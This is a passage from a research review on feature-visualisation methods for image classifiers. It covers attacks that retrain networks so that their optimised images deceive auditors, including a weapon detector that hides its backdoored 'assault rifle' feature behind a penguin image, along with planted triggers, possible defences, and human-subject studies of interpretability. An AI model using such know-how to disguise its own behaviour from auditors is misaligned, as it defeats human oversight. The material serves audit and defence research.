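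In some layers, however, the attack changed how the units responded to photographs as well as their pictures. Nanfack and colleagues compared each unit's ranking of photographs before and after retraining, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The average was 0.75 in AlexNet's fifth layer but −0.28 in its fourth. Because the fourth-layer units' responses had changed so much, their new pictures may be partly accurate.

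Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, made a cleaner separation. Their attack reshapes the network's response only in the region between the usual starting images and a chosen target image. In that region, the gradient at an image q points straight at the target qₜ:

gradient = γ(qₜ − q).

With step size η, each step of ordinary gradient ascent multiplies the distance to the target by 1 − ηγ. If ηγ is 0.1, less than 1% of the distance remains after 45 steps. The retraining also penalises any change in the network's activations on real photographs.

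A ResNet-50 was retrained so that the image optimised for its "wolf spider" score would resemble a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The resulting image had the dog's eyes and fur pattern and the green of the ball, but not the full scene. The network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%, and the score still separated wolf spiders from other classes almost perfectly.

They also showed how this could mislead an audit. They trained a weapon detector on top of a CLIP model, with every assault rifle labelled as harmless. Before the attack, the optimised image for the model's "assault rifle" feature clearly showed a rifle, which would have helped an auditor find the fault. Afterwards it showed a penguin. The detector still classified every assault rifle as harmless and caught 98.0% of other weapons, down from 99.3%.

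Larger networks were easier to disguise. When Bareeva and colleagues attacked 16 VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the smallest lost 51 percentage points of accuracy and the largest lost about 2. Larger networks seem to have more capacity to store a false picture without affecting anything else, but this comparison covers only one family of networks on small images.

Bareeva and colleagues also tried ProxPulse, a rival method, on the "wolf spider" score. With two settings, accuracy fell to 69.0% and 58.5%, and the pictures were no closer to the Dalmatian than those from the untouched network. ProxPulse was not designed for this task, since Nanfack and colleagues had used it to attack hidden layers. Still, the result suggests that a class score is harder to disguise than a hidden unit.

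### Checking the picture against photographs

Bareeva and colleagues propose checking the photographs that activate a feature most. Their attack is meant to leave these photographs unchanged, so a penguin in the optimised image and rifles in the photographs would reveal the manipulation. About 91 of the top 100 photographs for the rifle feature were the same before and after the attack, and none of them showed a penguin. For the wolf spider feature, about 72 of 100 were the same, and the highest-ranked photograph showed a Dalmatian.

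Both of Nanfack and colleagues' attacks show that an attacker can manipulate the top photographs too. Geirhos and colleagues therefore warn that even combining optimised images with photographs may not be reliable. The check against photographs is probably stronger for class scores than for hidden units, because a network whose "wolf spider" score responded most strongly to goldfish would usually misclassify goldfish, and an ordinary accuracy test would show the errors.

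The check is better at showing that a picture is false than at supplying a correct one. Photographs of wolf spiders at the top of the list only confirm the class label. They do not show whether the score depends on the spider or its web, and they cannot reveal a planted trigger that appears in none of the auditor's photographs. Yet finding features that nobody thought to photograph is one of the main reasons for optimising an image.

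Removing parts of the network may also help. When Nanfack and colleagues kept only the 30% of weights that mattered most to one disguised AlexNet unit, the unit's original picture reappeared. They then designed a second attack that changes which weights seem important, but left defences against it to future work.

How much this matters depends on who trained the network. Geirhos and colleagues advise against relying on optimised images when a regulator audits a company's model, because the company could have altered it. Someone who trained the network themselves has little reason to suspect such tampering. These attacks show that a network can easily be altered to give misleading images, but not that such images arise by accident. Evidence on that question comes from studies of unaltered networks, such as Geirhos and colleagues' finding that optimised images and photographs activate different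 units through most of Inception-V1.

### The ℓ1-q method

None of these studies tested the ℓ1-q method on planted triggers or disguised networks, and no other known study has. The benchmark and the competition also used a standard network, whereas Roberts and Tsiligkaridis designed their method for robust ones.

The closest experiment is in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020). It planted triggers in classifiers that distinguished pandas from aeroplanes, so that they classified any panda with the trigger as an aeroplane. It then made the classifiers robust with denoised smoothing, a variant of randomised smoothing that cleans each noisy copy of an image before classifying it. Finally, it altered photographs of pandas, with ℓ2 limits of 20 and 60 on the change, until the classifiers no longer labelled them as pandas. With only two classes, this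 is the same as optimising toward "aeroplane". Most of the altered photographs contained the trigger's pattern, although the published ones were chosen for their clarity.

This is encouraging for concept images from robust models. But with only two classes, the optimiser had few other ways to raise the score, and the budgets were dense. It is unclear whether a sparse budget would recover the trigger in a model with 1,000 classes.

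The benchmark's patches would suit such a test. A patch of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 values, and moving each by half the pixel range would use 6,144 of the MIT tutorial's budget of 7,760, so the budget is large enough to draw one. The same change has an ℓ2 norm of about 55, so adversarial training with a radius of 3 would not teach a network to ignore the patch, and researchers could plant it in a robust model.

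They would also need a robust network trained in the same way without the trigger, and would run both networks from the same noise images with the same random cut-offs. If people who did not know the class then described the pictures, how often they mentioned the trigger for the clean network would give the false-alarm rate. Repeating this with rarer triggers, down to the 7% frequency of the Granny Smith watermark, would show how common a feature has to be before people can see it in a sparse picture.

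A test on disguised networks could turn out differently from the published attacks. Gradient Slingshots guides an optimiser that takes small steps, but the first Frank-Wolfe step replaces the whole perturbation. With the tutorial's settings and a fixed cut-off, that step has an ℓ2 length of about 127, which is probably more than the distance from the starting noise to a typical photograph. It could easily carry the image out of the region the attacker reshaped. This would protect against an attacker who had prepared for ordinary gradient ascent, but one who knew the auditor would use ℓ1-q could retrain the network along the path ℓ1-q takes.

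## Experiments with people who read the images

Even when nobody has tampered with a network, a concept image explains something only if the person looking at it draws correct conclusions. Researchers have tested this with three kinds of task:

- In a naming task, people see an optimised image and say which class the network assigns to it.
- In a prediction task, people see images that strongly activate a unit and choose which of two new photographs will also activate it.
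- In an intervention task, people predict how a change to a photograph, such as covering part of it, will affect the network's response.

Success at one task doesn't imply success at another. Someone who sees a striped blue wing in a concept image may correctly name the class as "jay" and predict that a photograph of a jay will get a higher "jay" score than a photograph of a truck, but still not know whether covering the wing would lower the score. Only the intervention task tests whether a picture helps people judge a use claim. Ratings of how meaningful a picture looks, like those Boreiko and colleagues collected, measure none of these abilities.

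### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared optimised images with ordinary photographs as explanations of hidden units in Inception-V1. They made the optimised images with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. They then saw two new ImageNet photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one they thought activated the unit strongly. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

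In the first experiment, people chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% of the time with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Optimised images therefore gave people information about the units, but photographs gave them more. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

The second experiment found no significant difference between lay people and people who knew this kind of network. It also included a condition closer to how researchers usually publish concept images, with a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. In that condition, accuracy was about 65% with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, people could tell the answer from the optimised image in only about 30% of cases.

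Units that looked easy to interpret did only slightly better than randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not significant. This is mildly reassuring about hand-picked examples, but an experiment with ten participants could easily miss a moderate difference.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task on 767 units from nine networks, including ConvNeXt and two versions of CLIP. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. People scored about 80% with photographs for every network, and neither larger models nor more training data improved their scores. Optimised images were again less helpful than photographs.

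One of the nine networks was a robust ResNet-50. Its optimised images helped people significantly more than those of the standard ResNet-50, and more than those of any other network except Inception-V1. This result is better evidence for using robust models than the clearer pictures in MIT's tutorial, because people had to use the images to predict something. Photographs were still far more helpful, even for the robust network.

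Zimmermann and colleagues' task was also as easy as possible, because the two photographs came from the extremes of each unit's activation range. They repeated the task for a standard ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50 with slightly less extreme photographs, taking the strongly activating one from the 99th percentile. Accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance. People had learned something from the optimised images about what activates a unit most strongly, but little about how it responds to other photographs.

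Even the scores on the easy task may be too high. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones that ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which give almost no information about what activates the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could apparently use the weakly activating images to rule out one of the answers. Borowski's experiment could not reveal this, because the participants who saw no reference images saw no weakly activating images either.

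Colin and colleagues therefore used tasks that people could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. They showed 377 people an optimised image, nine photographs and heat maps for a feature of one of six vision transformers. People either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph or described the feature in words. On a scale where 50 is chance, clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and 71 for DINOv2, a model trained without labels. People were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, but their descriptions of those features agreed least. A viewer's confidence in an interpretation is therefore weak evidence that it is right. The study cannot show how much the optimised images contributed, because everyone also saw the photographs and heat maps.

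### Predicting what an occlusion does

Supporters of optimised images respond to the success of photographs by arguing that a viewer can't tell from photographs whether a dog's eyes or its face activates a unit, because the two nearly always appear together. An optimised image might show only the eyes. If so, it should help people predict how the unit's activation changes when someone covers part of a photograph.

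Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 × 90 pixels covered. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose which copy would activate the unit more. There were five groups of 50 people recruited online, and each person answered 18 questions. The two first authors also took the test in every condition.

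| Reference images | Online participants | First authors |
|---|---|---|
| Nine optimised images | 67% | 69% |
| Nine photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Four optimised images and five photographs | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

All four kinds of reference image helped a little, and none was significantly better than the others. The experiment does not support the idea that optimised images are especially good at separating causes from things that merely accompany them.

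The 60% baseline matters as much as the 67%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the utility of an explanation as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

For the optimised images, that is only 0.07. People without reference images could already guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky. Always choosing the copy with more of the main object visible scored 63%.

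Participants who saw optimised images also agreed with one another less than those who saw photographs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.14, compared with 0.33 for the photograph group.

The test may understate what people learned. The square covers about a sixth of a 224 × 224 image, so it can hide several features at once, and people did better when the two copies differed more in their effect on the unit. But these problems affected every group, so they don't explain why people who saw optimised images did no better than those who saw photographs.

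### Guessing a network's label

Researchers have mostly used class-targeted images in naming tasks. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images that other researchers had made to fool neural networks and asked them to guess the network's label. Most of their eight experiments had about 200 participants. For 48 images made to fool AlexNet, people picked the network's label over a random alternative 74% of the time. They also did better than chance when the alternative was the network's second choice, when they chose from all 48 labels, and when the images looked like television static.

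Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argued that this agreement between people and the network was weaker than it seemed. Zhou and Firestone had emphasised the share of people who did better than chance. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated how often the average person agreed with the network.

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
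|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| One label out of 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| One static image out of eight | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

With 48 labels, a person who matched the network on two of the 48 images counted as above chance. By the same method, about 45% of people who labelled the images without seeing them would count as agreeing with the network. People do get some information from these images, but usually not enough to identify the class.

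People's agreement with the network depended heavily on the answer options. Dujmović and colleagues gave people four options for each of ten of the images. Agreement was 49.8% when the alternatives were random, but fell to 28.5% when they shared an obvious feature of the image, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. One image, which the network labelled "volcano", contained a fluorescent orange curve. The competing options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could also explain the curve. The network was more than 99% confident when choosing from all 1,000 classes.

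A naming task needs to offer other blue birds as options to show that a picture looks specifically like a jay. The options White gave his students were too different to show this.

Another experiment by Dujmović and colleagues comes close to concept probing on standard networks. They started from random pixels and followed the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99% confident of a chosen class, without a sparse constraint or a smoothing prior. Two hundred people saw three such images at a time, along with photographs of the target class, and picked the image they thought matched. Overall, they did no better than chance, and no single image was matched correctly significantly more often than chance.

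Agreement among networks didn't help either. People saw 20 images that at least nine of ten networks had labelled identically. When given competing options, they chose the networks' label less often than chance.

Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could easily name the classes without knowing the options. They distinguished between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. The same distinction applies when someone who already knows that a concept image is for "white shark" finds a shark in it.

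### Robust models and human judgement

Images shaped by robust models do much better. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs so that a ResNet-50 would assign them to one of eight other animal categories. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be optimised toward "bird" or "crab". The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose among nine categories.

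When photographs were optimised within an ℓ2 budget of 30, using a network trained to resist ℓ2 perturbations of up to 3, people chose the target category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Images from the standard network had no such effect. Blending the photograph with a real one from the target category within the same budget also had no such effect, so the size of the change alone can't explain the result. When the optimiser started from uniform noise, people chose the target about 70% of the time, although the images for some categories were often unconvincing.

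These conditions resemble concept probing. The budget is close to the 35 that Roberts and Tsiligkaridis used for their dense images, and the network belongs to the same family and has the same robustness level as the one in MIT's tutorial. The viewing time was also short, so people probably did not puzzle out the answer. This is the best available evidence that people can recognise what robust models produce.

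But Gaziv and colleagues used broad categories, such as "bird" and "fish", so recognising one of their images is easier than telling a jay from a bluebird. They also tested only dense perturbations. A sparse constraint could make the main features stand out or leave out too many of them, and we can't tell which from these results.

### Agreeing on a label for different reasons

A person and a network can give an image the same label without using the same feature. Suppose a concept image contains a striped wing that adds 1 point to the network's "jay" score and a faint texture that adds 9. A person who notices the wing also says "jay". If someone blurs the wing in photographs of jays, the person may no longer recognise the bird, but the network's score falls by only 1 of the 10 points that the two features contribute.

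Robust training makes hidden textures less likely, but the same mismatch can occur with visible features. In a picture of a shark behind bars, a person may recognise the fin while the network responds mainly to the bars. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, people reported only a category, so their answers don't show whether they relied on the same features as the network. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that subtle adversarial changes influence people as well as networks, but this doesn't show that both respond for the same reason.

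Disagreement is equally hard to interpret. The orange curve may resemble part of a volcano to both the person and the network, but the person may need more evidence before choosing "volcano" over "table lamp".

A test of whether people and the network use the same features would have to measure both. If blurring the wing in photographs of jays harms the performance of both more than blurring an equally large patch of background, both probably use the wing.

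### How far results on units apply to classes

Most of the prediction and intervention experiments concern hidden units, whereas concept probing targets classes, which differ mainly in having names. Someone who knows that the class is "white shark" can predict, without seeing any concept image, that photographs of sharks will score higher than photographs of teapots. The usual prediction task, applied to classes, would therefore mostly measure knowledge of the name, and high accuracy would be little evidence that the concept image is informative.

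The near-chance results on moderately activating photographs may also be too pessimistic for classes, because class scores are probably more consistent than hidden units.

The intervention task carries over best, because a name doesn't reveal which features a network uses. Fel and colleagues applied this task to class scores when they tested MACO, their method with fixed Fourier magnitudes. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that 174 people saw optimised images from one of several methods, or no images, and judged which of two partly covered copies of a photograph the network would favour. Both the kind of image and the choice of network significantly affected their accuracy. The effect of the images could come from a difference between methods or just from seeing any image, but it suggests that optimised images can be informative about classes.

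People's success at identifying planted triggers from class images supports the same conclusion, although their answer options included the trigger's name. None of these studies tested sparse images made with the ℓ1-q method.

### A direct test of sparse class images

The most useful experiment would ask whether a sparse concept image helps people predict what a network relies on, beyond what they would guess from the class name. It could work as follows:

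1. Choose 40 ImageNet classes at random. For each, make nine sparse images with a robust ResNet-50 from nine noise images, keep pixel values within the displayable range, and discard none.
2. Have people who haven't seen the concept images list visible features in new photographs of each class, such as a shark's fin and the bars of a cage.
3. Make two copies of each photograph with a different feature removed from each, covering equal areas. Fill the gaps by two methods, and keep only pairs for which both methods agree on which removal lowers the class score more.
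4. Run a pilot in which people see only the class name. Select equal numbers of pairs that most of them get right and most get wrong, so that common sense alone scores close to 50%.
5. Ask new participants which removal lowers the score more. Everyone learns the class name, and each person belongs to one of five groups.

| Group | What people see besides the name | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | Nothing | Measures what people can guess |
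| Sparse | The nine sparse concept images | Tests the method |
| Dense | Nine ℓ2 images with matching class scores | Shows whether sparsity helps |
| Scrambled | Nine sparse images from the same network with its last layer randomised | Shows whether any picture would help |
| Photographs | The nine photographs with the highest class scores | Provides a simple alternative |

The name-only group needs new people, because the pilot group's luck partly determined which pairs went into the test. The scrambled group controls for the possibility that seeing any picture makes people think harder about visual details, which could improve their answers even if the picture contained nothing about the class.

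With a baseline of 50%, about 800 independent answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of seven points, the size of the gain in the 2021 occlusion experiment. Answers from the same person or about the same photograph are not independent, so 100 people per group answering 20 questions each would be safer. The analysis should allow for differences between people, photographs and classes.

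A separate group who don't know the class names should describe the sparse images freely and then choose among closely related classes. This would test naming without giving the answer away in the main experiment. Each person in this group should see only a few classes, because free descriptions take time. In the user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), people needed 25 minutes on average to describe two features and predict where they would appear.

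The researchers could also use the same answers to test whether pictures from a robust network help people understand a standard one. They would remove the same features, score the photographs with a standard ResNet-50, and look at the pairs where the two networks disagree. If the sparse group mostly gave the robust network's answer on those pairs, the group's pictures would be misleading guides to the standard network, even if people could read them clearly.
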